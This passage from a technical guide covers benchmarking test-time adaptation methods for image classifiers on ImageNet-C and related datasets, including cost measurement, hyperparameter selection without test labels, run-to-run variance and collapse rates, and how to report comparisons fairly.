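The main experiment used shuffled classes and a reset after each corruption, which suits some methods better than others. LAME, for example, which relies on class order, was worse than no adaptation in all 240 evaluations. Time limits also changed the rankings in additional tests on other datasets, networks and hardware. On ViT-Base, NEO never came first in an untimed evaluation but won 81 of 225 timed ones.

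### What to measure

An evaluator who wants to include these costs needs five pieces of information for each method:

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time per prediction | Computing time before the prediction and after it, with the slowest cases as well as the average |
| Time to fill a batch | $(B-1)/r$ for the first input and half that on average, at the arrival rate expected in use |
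| Throughput | Inputs per second over a long run, including all updates |
| Memory | The peak during adaptation, at the batch size used |
| Hardware | Processor, graphics card, numerical precision and software versions |

Throughput is easy to confuse with the time it takes to get a prediction. The unadapted ResNet-50 in *Tempora* processes 64 images in 38.7 milliseconds, which is about 1,650 images per second, or 0.6 milliseconds per image. But each image's prediction takes the full 38.7 milliseconds, because the model returns all 64 together.

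The order in which a method updates and predicts determines which predictions the update delays. Tent predicts after 41.1 milliseconds and then spends another 56.1 milliseconds on the update, which can delay only the next batch. If batches arrive far enough apart, the update causes no delay. A method that updates first delays the current prediction. *AdaShadow* (2024) measured this delay for one such method, EcoTTA, on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer for use in devices. Each prediction came only after a forward pass, a backward pass to compute the gradients, and a second forward pass. The backward pass took more than half the total time.

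Timing on a graphics card also needs care, because the program can move on before the card has finished its work. Alfarra and colleagues make the program wait for the card before starting or stopping the timer. A few warm-up batches, which *Tempora* also uses, keep one-off start-up delays out of the average.

Memory can limit how many test points a method uses at once. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found that 16 was the largest batch that fit in memory for methods that compute gradients when tested on a Jetson Orin Nano. A comparison at a batch size of 64 would be of little use to someone with that device. Methods without gradients can need much less memory. *LeanTTA* (2025) reports a peak of 11.2 MB on a ResNet-18, about a tenth of what similarly accurate methods use.

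Adaptation can also add little to peak memory. Danilowski and colleagues found that, on a Raspberry Pi 4B, SHOT's peak memory was 1.08 times the unadapted model's. For T3A, which adjusts only the classifier's last layer, the ratio to the unadapted model was 1.05.

Times in seconds rarely carry over to another machine, so it helps to report them as multiples of the unadapted model's time on the same hardware. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* took 1.10 times as long as the unadapted model on a server and 1.07 times on the Jetson. Such ratios are less reliable between a GPU and a CPU. When *Tempora* moved its tests to a Raspberry Pi 5, different methods won, because software for computing gradients is less optimized for CPUs. The final timings should therefore come from the device that will run the model.

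## Tuning settings and measuring variation between runs

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared SHOT and Tent on CIFAR-10-C, resetting the model after each batch. When they used the test labels to choose each method's settings, SHOT reached 86.2% accuracy and Tent 84.8%. They also tried 12 ways of choosing settings without labels, and Tent was more accurate with all of them. Tent's accuracy ranged from 76.0% to 84.2%, while SHOT's ranged from 36.5% to 78.4% and was nearly always below the unadapted model's 70.6%.

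A ranking of methods can therefore depend on how the evaluator tuned them. It can also depend on luck, because a method with fixed settings may work well on one ordering of the stream and collapse on another.

### Labels used for tuning

The number of observed test points includes only the test inputs a method receives while it runs. Suppose an evaluator tries eight learning rates for MEMO on the test set and reports the best score. Each prediction still uses one test input, but the learning rate depends on the labels of the whole test set, so a user without labels could not choose it the same way.

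Reporting the best score also favours methods with more settings to try, even if the settings make no difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight runs will be about 2.8 points above the average, and the best of 16 about 3.5 points.

Choosing settings on the test inputs can also give a method extra test information, even without labels. An evaluator might run Tent over the same stream with eight learning rates and keep the run with the lowest average entropy. The predictions reported for the first images then depend on the last ones, so the procedure is a whole-set method. Tuning on separate inputs avoids this.

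### Four ways to choose settings

| Practice | Information it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' defaults | Often unstated in the original paper | May not suit a new dataset, network or batch size |
| Held-out corruption types | Labelled images with other corruptions | The real shift may be different |
| Best result with test labels | Labels for the test set | Overstates what users can achieve |
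| Selection without test labels | Unlabelled test inputs, or labelled data from elsewhere | May choose a collapsed model |

Running an older method with its default settings can make it look worse than it is. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, give the example of AdaContrast, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image similar features. Its designers compared it with Tent on a new dataset but kept Tent's default settings. Rusak and colleagues tuned entropy minimization themselves and lowered the ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 51.6, compared with 53.5 for Tent. Part of the gain may come from extra passes over the test images, since the number of passes was one of the settings they tuned.

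ImageNet-C's four held-out corruption types are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Zhang and colleagues tuned MEMO on held-out corruption types, and Rusak and colleagues recommend tuning on these four and keeping the same settings for other datasets. Settings chosen this way also worked on ImageNet-R, where Rusak and colleagues' best method lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 54.1%. This approach keeps the test scores out of the tuning, but the tuning and test data are not fully separate, because the held-out types use the same 50,000 photographs as the test and speckle noise resembles some of the test corruptions.

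They also recommend comparing new methods with well-tuned simple ones and starting from the most robust model available. They consider the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice of which parameters to train the most important settings. A ResNet-50 did better on the held-out corruptions when they trained only the normalization scales and shifts (48.9 mCE) than when they trained all parameters (51.5). With a vision transformer and a different loss, training all parameters gave better results on the test corruptions (43.5 mCE against 51.8).

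Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, compared methods using settings chosen with test labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, cite that study as evidence that methods are very sensitive to their settings and that it is hard to design one that works across different kinds of shift. They object that scores obtained this way overstate performance in practice and may favour methods with more settings. The scores are still useful as an upper limit on what tuning could achieve.

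### How the selection rule changes the ranking

Cygert and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets, mostly with batches of ten. They ran each tunable method with several learning rates and momentum values, repeated every run three times, and then used different rules to choose among the settings.

One rule picks the settings that give the highest accuracy on labelled source images, and another uses the settings that worked best on a different dataset. Three rules use only the unlabelled test images and pick the settings that give the most agreement between predictions on altered copies (consistency), the tightest groups of images in feature space (density), or the lowest entropy. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. RMT-SF learns from a slowly changing copy of the model. LAME is not in the table because it needs no tuning.

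| Method | Test labels | 100 test labels | Source accuracy | Other dataset | Consistency | Density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| EATA | 50.9 | 49.5 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 13.5 |
| SAR | 49.0 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| MEMO | 48.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| RMT-SF | 48.9 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
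| Tent | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 16.4 |

EATA ranks second when settings are chosen using test labels, but Tent beats it under four of the five selection rules that don't use them. The selection rule can also reverse a comparison between a streaming method like EATA and a single-point method like MEMO. EATA scores 2.1 points higher than MEMO when settings are chosen using test labels, but 1.1 points lower when they are chosen using source accuracy. MEMO's scores vary little because its updates don't accumulate.

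The small batches also help MEMO in this comparison. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-100-C and settings chosen by source accuracy, EATA was 6.4 points ahead of MEMO.

A measure that a method already optimizes is a poor guide for choosing its settings. On ImageNet-C, choosing Tent's settings by lowest entropy gave 1.5% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, because a collapsed model is very confident and so has low entropy. Cygert and colleagues got better results when they used consistency to tune entropy-based methods and density to tune consistency-based ones. But they found these pairings from results on the same five datasets, and the pairings were less reliable on longer streams. When they repeated ImageNet-R ten times, the accuracy of AdaContrast tuned by density fell from 39.2% to 7.4%.

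Settings chosen on another dataset can fail in the same way. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent reached 59.6% with settings chosen on ImageNet-C, but only 28.7% when the stream was ten times as long. The best settings still gave 60.4% on the longer stream, so the evaluator should tune on streams about as long as the test streams.

Using labels for 100 random test images to choose settings usually gave accuracy within about a point of the best. An accuracy estimate from 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points, so it can be used to reject a collapsed model but not to separate two good ones. For EATA on ImageNet-C, however, the chosen settings fell 3.7 points short of the best.

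Sometimes it is better not to adapt the model. Ericsson and colleagues also tested on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four visual styles, where the unadapted model was 57.0% accurate. They included this model among the candidates, but every label-free rule still chose settings that averaged less than 57.0%. The best rule for each method averaged 55.9% for Tent and 35.6% for SHOT.

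### Learning rate and batch size

Smaller batches mean more updates, so the evaluator has to choose a streaming method's learning rate again whenever the batch size $B$ changes. With ordinary gradient descent (SGD), the rate should be proportional to $B$. Adam, another common optimizer, needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its typical recent size. In small batches, that size is mostly noise, about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$ if single-image gradients have standard deviation $\sigma$. Over a stream of $M$ inputs, with learning rate $\eta$ and average gradient $g$, the weights then move by a total of about

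$$\frac{M}{B}\,\eta\,\frac{g}{\sigma/\sqrt{B}} = \frac{\eta M g}{\sigma\sqrt{B}}$$

so the learning rate should be proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. Going from single images to batches of 64 multiplies it by 8 with Adam and by 64 with SGD.

Hwang and colleagues found that this difference mattered for OriTTA, which uses Adam. When they scaled its learning rate in proportion to $B$, OriTTA changed the model too much at batch sizes of 16 and above and had to reset during every corruption. With the square-root rule, it needed no resets.

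Some published code departs from these rules by doubling the scaled learning rate at a batch size of 1 for SAR and two newer entropy-based methods, DeYO and ReCAP. EATA, run with its own published rule, scored 30.8% on single images from a class-ordered stream but less than 20% with batches of four to eight. Either the batch size or the learning rate could be responsible for the difference, and only a new search at each batch size would show which.

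### An equal tuning budget

Cygert and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for Tent and 16 for EATA and SAR, which have more settings. This gave EATA and SAR more chances to score well when the best combination was selected using test labels. Hwang and colleagues chose OriTTA's constants on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 but ran the other methods with published settings. On that benchmark, OriTTA led by 2.7 points with shuffled classes and a reset after each corruption. With the same constants on ViT-Base, it led by 0.6 points. Hwang and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to layer normalization, which keeps the other methods stable, but the unequal tuning may also have contributed.

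An evaluator can give every method the same budget as follows:

1. Set the number of combinations per method in advance, for example 16, and include the authors' defaults.
2. Draw the other combinations at random from ranges written down before any runs.
3. Run all of them on the same held-out corruption types, with the batch size, class order and stream length planned for the test.
4. Use several stream orders for each combination, so that one lucky run does not decide the choice.
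5. Fix the chosen settings before running the test set.

Slow single-point methods can use fewer images for tuning. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, MEMO would take about half an hour on a random sample of 2,000 images instead of 13.5 hours on all 50,000. Streaming methods cannot use this shortcut, because a learning rate that is safe for 2,000 images may make the model collapse after 20,000.

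### Why the usual standard error is too small

For $n$ independent predictions with accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50,000 images at 50% accuracy, this is 0.22 percentage points. The formula suits single-point methods, but predictions that share a batch or an adapted model are not independent. Poor batch statistics can cause many errors in the same batch, and a bad early update can affect every later prediction.

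The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, accounts for such groups. If predictions come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether two predictions in the same group are correct, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. The table shows how much it can matter for 50,000 images at 50% accuracy. The correlations are only examples.

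| Class of method | Group | $m$ | $\rho$ | Design effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point | One image | 1 | – | 1 | 0.22 points |
| Batch | One batch | 64 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.29 points |
| Streaming | The whole run | 50,000 | 0.001 | 51 | 1.60 points |

Even a tiny correlation matters when the group is the whole run. Lengthening the stream hardly reduces the standard error, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)\rho}$, or 1.58 points in this example, as the number of images grows. A single run contains only one group, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole stream in new orders to measure how much runs differ. With $R$ runs whose scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{R}$.

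Every run uses the same photographs, so repeating the stream does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. A method whose score varies by 0.05 points between orders could still score differently on new photographs. Resampling the photographs, with all corrupted versions of each kept together, estimates that uncertainty.

### Spread and collapse at batch size 1

Hwang and colleagues ran seven methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one image at a time, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. They drew ten stream orders and used the same ten for every method. In the class-blocked streams, all images of one class arrived together. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs. SaTeen is another recent entropy-based method.

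| Method | Reset after each corruption, shuffled | Reset after each corruption, class-blocked | No reset, shuffled | No reset, class-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 ± 0.40 | 24.9 ± 0.80 | 1.3 ± 0.28 | 1.7 ± 0.39 |
| EATA | 38.2 ± 0.21 | 30.8 ± 0.19 | 27.3 ± 1.91 | 7.6 ± 1.19 |
| SAR | 35.9 ± 0.11 | 35.9 ± 0.15 | 12.7 ± 0.59 | 21.6 ± 10.86 |
| DeYO | 42.9 ± 1.95 | 43.2 ± 1.74 | 12.5 ± 0.55 | 12.4 ± 0.84 |
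| ReCAP | 46.9 ± 1.52 | 46.3 ± 2.10 | 13.9 ± 8.28 | 10.9 ± 1.02 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 ± 2.20 | 44.9 ± 1.84 | 10.8 ± 0.67 | 11.8 ± 1.78 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 ± 0.05 | 49.0 ± 0.10 | 40.8 ± 1.02 | 42.0 ± 0.78 |

Some of these standard deviations are many times the usual standard error, even though each run contains 750,000 predictions. Class order can also increase the variation. On CIFAR-10-C, OriTTA's standard deviation was 1.51 points when each class arrived as a block of 1,000 images, compared with 0.08 when the classes were shuffled.

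With resets, most of the variation in DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen came from three corruptions: fog, zoom blur and elastic distortion. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran each of these corruptions 100 times with shuffled classes. They counted a fog run as collapsed if its accuracy was below 5%.

| Method | Fog accuracy | Runs that collapsed on fog |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 100% |
| EATA | 46.2 ± 2.1 | 0% |
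| SAR | 33.2 ± 2.2 | 0% |
| DeYO | 21.0 ± 25.2 | 66% |
| ReCAP | 39.2 ± 25.4 | 33% |
| SaTeen | 23.6 ± 27.7 | 62% |
| OriTTA | 59.0 ± 0.2 | 0% |

DeYO's mean of 21.0% is misleading because a typical run scores nowhere near it. If the collapsed runs scored about 1%, the others must have averaged about 60%, slightly better than OriTTA. ReCAP and SaTeen show the same pattern, averaging about 58% and 60% in the runs that did not collapse. These methods work well on fog when they remain stable, but they often collapse.

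The design effect for DeYO is about 19,000, so one run of 50,000 images estimates DeYO's expected accuracy on fog about as precisely as three independent predictions would.

A small spread does not rule out collapse either. Tent's scores on fog hardly varied because it collapsed every time.

Other studies found much less variation. Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with three random seeds, and the standard deviation was about a hundredth of the improvements they reported. They did not adapt to single images, so their results give little reason to expect the same stability at a batch size of 1.

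The evaluation code can also contribute to a collapse. When SAR detects a problem, it restores a saved copy of the model. In the runs without resets, the published code overwrote that copy with the current model at the start of each corruption, when the model was often already damaged. On the class-blocked stream, SAR restored the saved copy about 9,000 times per run and averaged 21.6%. Hwang and colleagues then gave SAR the collapse detector from OriTTA, which checks whether the model assigns many of its stored images to one class, and changed SAR to restore the source model instead. With these changes, SAR reset three times per run and reached 38.5%.

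The setting with the highest mean accuracy may not have the smallest spread. When Hwang and colleagues replaced Adam with SGD in OriTTA, its average accuracy on class-blocked streams with resets rose from 49.0% to 50.9%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.10 to 0.32 points. They kept Adam, partly for its stability.

### Pairing the runs

Giving every method the same stream orders allows the evaluator to subtract one method's score from another's within each run. If the scores have standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$ and correlation $r$, the standard error of the average difference over $R$ runs is

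$$\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2r s_a s_b}{R}}$$

With ten runs per method and standard deviations of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores is 0.89 points if their scores are uncorrelated and 0.40 if their correlation is 0.8. Pairing runs by test order helps less when the methods collapse on different orders, because this lowers the correlation.

Variation between runs matters most when results are close. On ViT-Base, with class-blocked streams and no resets, OriTTA scored 62.0% and SaTeen 61.6%. If the ten runs of each method are treated as unrelated, the difference is 0.36 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is too uncertain to establish which method is better. Both methods were tested on the same streams, so comparing them run by run could give a clearer answer.

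The random seed has to affect the stream as well as the method. Hwang and colleagues found that an early version of their code put the class-blocked stream in the same order for every seed, and they fixed this before producing the published results. Saving the list of image numbers for each run makes such mistakes easy to spot.

Ten stream orders are a reasonable minimum, and the evaluator should report the mean, standard deviation and collapse rate for each method. The evaluator should define collapse before the test, for example as accuracy below 5% on ImageNet-C or below half the unadapted model's accuracy. Three runs are too few to detect collapse reliably, because at ReCAP's collapse rate of 33% on fog, all three would avoid collapse 30% of the time.

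If none of ten runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred such runs, that limit falls to 3%. If any of the first ten runs collapses, or the scores fall into two separate groups, it is worth running more orders on the corruptions responsible, as Hwang and colleagues did.

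## Writing up the comparison

The main ImageNet table in the MEMO paper lists methods that use one test image alongside methods that use thousands. Zhang and colleagues shade the rows of methods that need more than one test image. Those methods have a "Yes" in the second column below. The ImageNet-C columns give mCE and the others give error rates, so lower is better in every column.

| Method | Shaded | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | RVT*-small, ImageNet-A |
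|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Test-time augmentation | | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-point BN adaptation | | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| BN adaptation, 256 images | Yes | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Tent, online | Yes | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |
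| Tent, episodic | Yes | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | – | – | – |
| Tent, all parameters | Yes | – | – | – | 44.7 | 74.1 | 81.1 |

The text also includes the warning that "the evaluation protocols are different". MEMO predicts each image right after adapting to it, BN adaptation predicts 256 images together, and online Tent keeps adapting throughout the test. The abstract limits its state-of-the-art claim to "the setting in which only one test point is available".

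This is more than many papers disclose, but the shading only separates methods that use one test image from methods that use more. Episodic Tent and online Tent have the same shade, although episodic Tent used 64 images per prediction and online Tent used about half the test set on average. The table also leaves out computation, which is far higher for MEMO than for the methods in the shaded rows.

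### The ResNet-50 results with the conditions added

The next table adds the missing conditions to the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-R. *Adapt in the Wild* counts 65 forward and 64 backward passes per image for MEMO, and one of each for online Tent. The other counts follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Observed test points | When it predicts | Reset | Forward + backward passes per image | Error |
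|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | On arrival | Not needed | 1 + 0 | 63.9% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | On arrival | Not needed | 64 + 0 | 61.3% |
| Single-point BN adaptation | 1 | On arrival | After each image | 1 + 0 | 61.1% |
| MEMO | 1 | After updating on the image | After each image | 65 + 64 | 58.8% |
| Tent, episodic | 64 | After updating on the batch | After each batch | 2 + 1 | 61.0% |
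| BN adaptation | 256 | When the batch is full | After each batch | 1 + 0 | 59.7% |
| Tent, online | About 15,000 on average | When the batch is full, before the update | Never | 1 + 1 | 57.7% |

Filling in these columns can reveal gaps in a paper's description. Zhang and colleagues write that online Tent "continually adapts throughout evaluation". That is clear for ImageNet-R, but ImageNet-C consists of 75 separate sets, and the phrase doesn't specify whether they reset the model between sets.

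The most direct comparisons are between rows with the same number of test points. MEMO beats single-point BN adaptation on all three datasets with both networks, while test-time augmentation beats MEMO on ImageNet-A with both. These methods still differ in computation, so MEMO's extra passes may explain part of its lead over single-point BN adaptation.

### What an unequal comparison can show

When the better-scoring method observed more test points than its rival, its lead may come from the method, the extra data, or both, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Extra test data can't explain the lead if the better-scoring method observed fewer points.

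On ImageNet-R, for example, MEMO beat BN adaptation while observing fewer test points. MEMO used one image per prediction and BN adaptation used 256, but MEMO's error was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference of about 270 of the 30,000 images. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points. Both methods classified the same images, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper reports no error bars.

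*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) also puts MEMO ahead on ImageNet-R. With a ResNet-50, MEMO reached 40.9% accuracy and BN adaptation reached 39.6% with batches of 64. With batches of ten, BN adaptation reached 36.2%, no better than the unadapted model.

Two other explanations for MEMO's lead remain. One is that MEMO uses more computation, since it makes 129 passes per image and BN adaptation makes one. Averaging predictions over 64 copies doesn't explain the lead by itself, because test-time augmentation does this and had an error of 61.3%, but MEMO's gradient step also adds computation.

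The other explanation is that BN adaptation works poorly on ImageNet-R. Schneider and colleagues found an error of 59.9% even with 2,048 images per batch, so a larger batch would probably not have closed the gap. A different method might make better use of the extra images. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, EATA reached 49.2% accuracy with batches of 64, well above MEMO. But their stream repeated ImageNet-R 20 times, so EATA had already trained on most of the images it was classifying.

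The result also depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 trained on more heavily altered images (DeepAugment and AugMix), BN adaptation had a lower error than MEMO on ImageNet-R (48.8% against 49.2%).

On the ordinary ResNet-50, online Tent beats MEMO by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and by 15.5 on ImageNet-C, but it uses more test images. The earlier control, which ran Tent on single images, suggests that most of the ImageNet-C gap comes from the extra images, but the main table does not show this.

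| Result | Sound sentence | Unsound sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO beats BN adaptation on ImageNet-R | "With a ResNet-50, MEMO had a lower error than BN adaptation (58.8% against 59.7%), although it used one test image per prediction instead of 256." | "MEMO beats BN adaptation, so other test images are no help on ImageNet-R." |
| Online Tent beats MEMO on ImageNet-C | "Tent, which learned from the whole stream so far, scored 54.4 mCE, and MEMO, which used one image at a time, scored 69.9." | "Tent's loss is better than MEMO's, lowering mCE by a further 15.5 points." |

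The unsound sentence about ImageNet-R generalizes from one batch method to all uses of other images, and online Tent's 57.7% is evidence against that generalization. The one about ImageNet-C attributes a gain to Tent's loss when the gain also depends on thousands of extra images.

### Two proposals for reporting

Schneider and colleagues propose three scores for each model on ImageNet-C, with 1, 8 and 50,000 images available for adaptation. The three scores can show differences that a single score would miss. For example, the ranking of the two robust ResNet-50s described earlier changed as more images became available.

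The label "n = 1" could refer to the unadapted model, whose score comes first in the paper's main table (76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50), or to the model adapted to one image (71.4). The "full" column uses 50,000 images for the ordinary ResNet-50 but 4,096 for the other models. The gap between 8 and 50,000 images is also large. This matters little for BN adaptation, which improves little beyond 64 images, but other methods may keep improving, so a score at 64 is a useful addition.

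The proposal also assumes a batch method, for which $n$ is the number of observed test points. A streaming method needs the adapt-and-freeze test described earlier to get a comparable score.

Su and colleagues propose comparing two methods only if both follow the same protocol among the four described earlier. Their main table has one column for the protocol and another that rates the protocol's assumptions as weak, medium or strong.

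But their rule does not account for how many test points a method observes. MEMO and online Tent would both count as one-pass methods with ordinary training, although MEMO observes one image and online Tent observes about 25,000. The two proposals therefore work best together, with a protocol column and separate scores for different numbers of images.

### Which score should come first

The argument for putting adapted scores first is that many real shifts persist. Schneider and colleagues give the examples of medical imaging and visual quality inspection, where the same scanner or dirty lens affects image after image. A single-image score understates how well a model could do in these settings, and they argue that benchmarks built around this score steer research away from such applications.

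The argument against adapted scores is that they depend on data that many users lack. Someone who wants to identify one photograph has no batch. Even users who have a batch may not get the benefit seen on the benchmark. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) found that adapting BN statistics helps significantly with only a narrow set of shifts and makes some results worse.

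Benchmark streams are also unusually tidy. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) points out that the standard protocol applies the highest severity throughout the stream and includes only images from known classes. It adds that methods implicitly benefit from the predictable order.

When a paper isn't aimed at a particular use, the single-image score is the better default because it requires the least data. A hospital with thousands of scans can still run MEMO on each one, given enough computing time, but a user with one scan can't run BN adaptation on 256. The paper should also report the streaming score, since omitting it on ImageNet-C would hide a 15.5-point improvement available to anyone with a long, steady stream. If the paper is about such a stream, the streaming score should come first.

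### Does every method win its own category?

Separate categories risk making every method the best at something if researchers compare each method only with others of its own class, or if they choose the categories after seeing the results.

A better rule is to define each category by the data available to the user and to enter every method that can run on that data. A single-point method then competes in all the categories, because having a stream doesn't prevent anyone from using one image at a time. Applying this rule to the MEMO table gives the following winners:

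| Test images available | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | RVT*-small, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | MEMO | MEMO | Augmentation | MEMO | MEMO | Augmentation |
| One batch of up to 256 | BN adaptation | MEMO | Augmentation | MEMO | MEMO | Augmentation |
| The stream so far | Tent, online | Tent, online | Augmentation | MEMO | MEMO | Augmentation |

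Even with separate categories, single-point BN adaptation, episodic Tent and the version of Tent that trains all parameters never win. With RVT*-small, extra test images do not change the winner on any dataset. The categories therefore show where more data helps.

Adding categories for computation, altered training and class order would soon leave only one or two methods in each category. It is better to keep a few categories based on data and report the other conditions as columns in the table.

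### What to disclose

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Source model | Network, normalization layers, exact weights and score before adaptation |
| Test inputs | Dataset, severity and number of inputs scored |
| Observed test points | Batch size, altered copies, what the method carries forward and the average count |
| Prediction timing | Order of predicting and updating, and number of passes over the test set |
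| Resets | What triggers a reset and what it restores |
| Stream | Order of classes and shifts, length and any repeated inputs |
| Training requirements | Changes to source training and any stored training statistics |
| Settings | How the evaluator chose them, with which labels and how many attempts |
| Runs | Number of stream orders, mean, standard deviation and collapsed runs |
| Cost | Passes per input, time, peak memory and hardware |
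| Origin of scores | Which numbers are estimates or come from other papers |

Some of these items look minor but can make scores incomparable. *Tempora* drops the last 16 images of each ImageNet-C run to keep all batches the same size, so it scores 49,984 images instead of 50,000. This hardly affects the average, but anyone reproducing the result needs to know. The word "episodic" is not enough to specify when resets happen, because Alfarra and colleagues, like *Tempora*, use it for a reset between corruptions, not between batches.

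Stream length can change the conclusion of a comparison, because methods that perform about equally on a short stream can differ widely on a longer one. Sójka and colleagues tested a method in which a second copy of the model, called the teacher, guides the adapting one. On the ordinary ImageNet-C stream, a slowly changing teacher gave 35.5% accuracy and a frozen one gave 35.4%. When they repeated the stream 20 times, the slowly changing teacher gave 22.1% and the frozen one gave 36.9%.

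Running times alone are easy to misread. On ImageNet-C, MEMO took 509 times as long as Tent in *Adapt in the Wild* (55,980 seconds against 110), but only 38 times as long in the tests by Cygert and colleagues (47,344 against 1,256). The studies used different graphics cards and batch sizes. Counting passes gives a ratio of about 65, which doesn't depend on the hardware but leaves out the time it takes to create the copies. Reporting both passes and time gives readers a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware and a measure that includes creating the copies.

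Sometimes the number of passes has to be counted during the run. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that in the same test, EATA, which skips some images, made 26,196 backward passes for 50,000 images.

Scores copied from another paper need a label because source models can differ between papers. Su and colleagues report an error of 80.7% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, while Alfarra and colleagues report 82.0%. A table that mixed their results would contain a 1.3-point difference unrelated to adaptation. Zhang and colleagues handle this well by marking the TTT scores they took from the TTT paper with an asterisk. Sójka and colleagues use an asterisk to mark MEMO's score on CCC as an approximation.

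### A results table and a model paragraph

The template below has one row for each class of method. $B$ is the batch size and $M$ is the length of the stream between resets. The caption should give the dataset, severity, metric, source model and stream order.

| Method | Observed test points | When it predicts | Reset | Training requirements | Passes per input | Time relative to unadapted model | Score, mean ± s.d. | Collapsed runs |
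|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 1 | On arrival | Not needed | None | 1 + 0 | 1 | | |
| Single-point method | 1 | On arrival, or after its own update | After each input | | | | | |
| Batch method | $B$ | When the batch is full | After each batch | | | | | |
| Streaming method | $(M+B)/2$ on average | Before or after each update | At known shifts, on detected collapse, or never | | | | | |
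| Whole-set method | $M$ | After the last training pass | After each test set | | | | | |

A method that runs at several batch sizes gets one row for each. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* similarly reports TACT's accuracy and standard deviation at five batch sizes from 1 to 128. Adding the number of observed test points would show that this number is almost the same at all five sizes.

The text should repeat the conditions that matter most, because readers often quote a sentence without its table. For the ImageNet-R results, a paragraph could read:

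On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 had 63.9% error before adaptation. MEMO reduced this to 58.8%, the lowest error among methods that use one test image per prediction. BN adaptation reached 59.7% with batches of 256, so extra test images do not explain MEMO's lead over it. MEMO's extra computation might explain the lead, since MEMO needs 65 forward and 64 backward passes per image, while BN adaptation needs one forward pass. Online Tent reached 57.7% with batches of 64. Because it ran without resets, each prediction used about 15,000 images on average, and its lead over MEMO reflects both the method and the additional images. These results have no error bars, so repeated runs are needed to confirm differences of about one point.

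### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can make most of these checks from the paper alone. The two checks on stream order and the first batch require the code or the saved predictions.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the unadapted model have the same score wherever the numbers come from? | Copied results from a different source model |
| Does every row with a batch size of 1 state what the method carries forward? | A streaming method that looks like a single-point one |
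| Do all the scores use the same metric and severity? | Comparing an mCE with an error rate |
| If two methods used different numbers of test points, does the text give both numbers? | Crediting a method for its extra data |
| Does a single-point method score the same when the stream order changes? | Information passing between inputs |
| Does online Tent match BN adaptation with $N = 0$ on the first batch? | An update before the first prediction, or a model that has already adapted |
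| Did anyone use test labels to choose settings? | Scores that a user without labels could not reach |
| Do the results cover several stream orders and count collapses? | A ranking based on one lucky run |
| Do the numbers in the text match those in the tables? | A wrong figure that later papers may copy |

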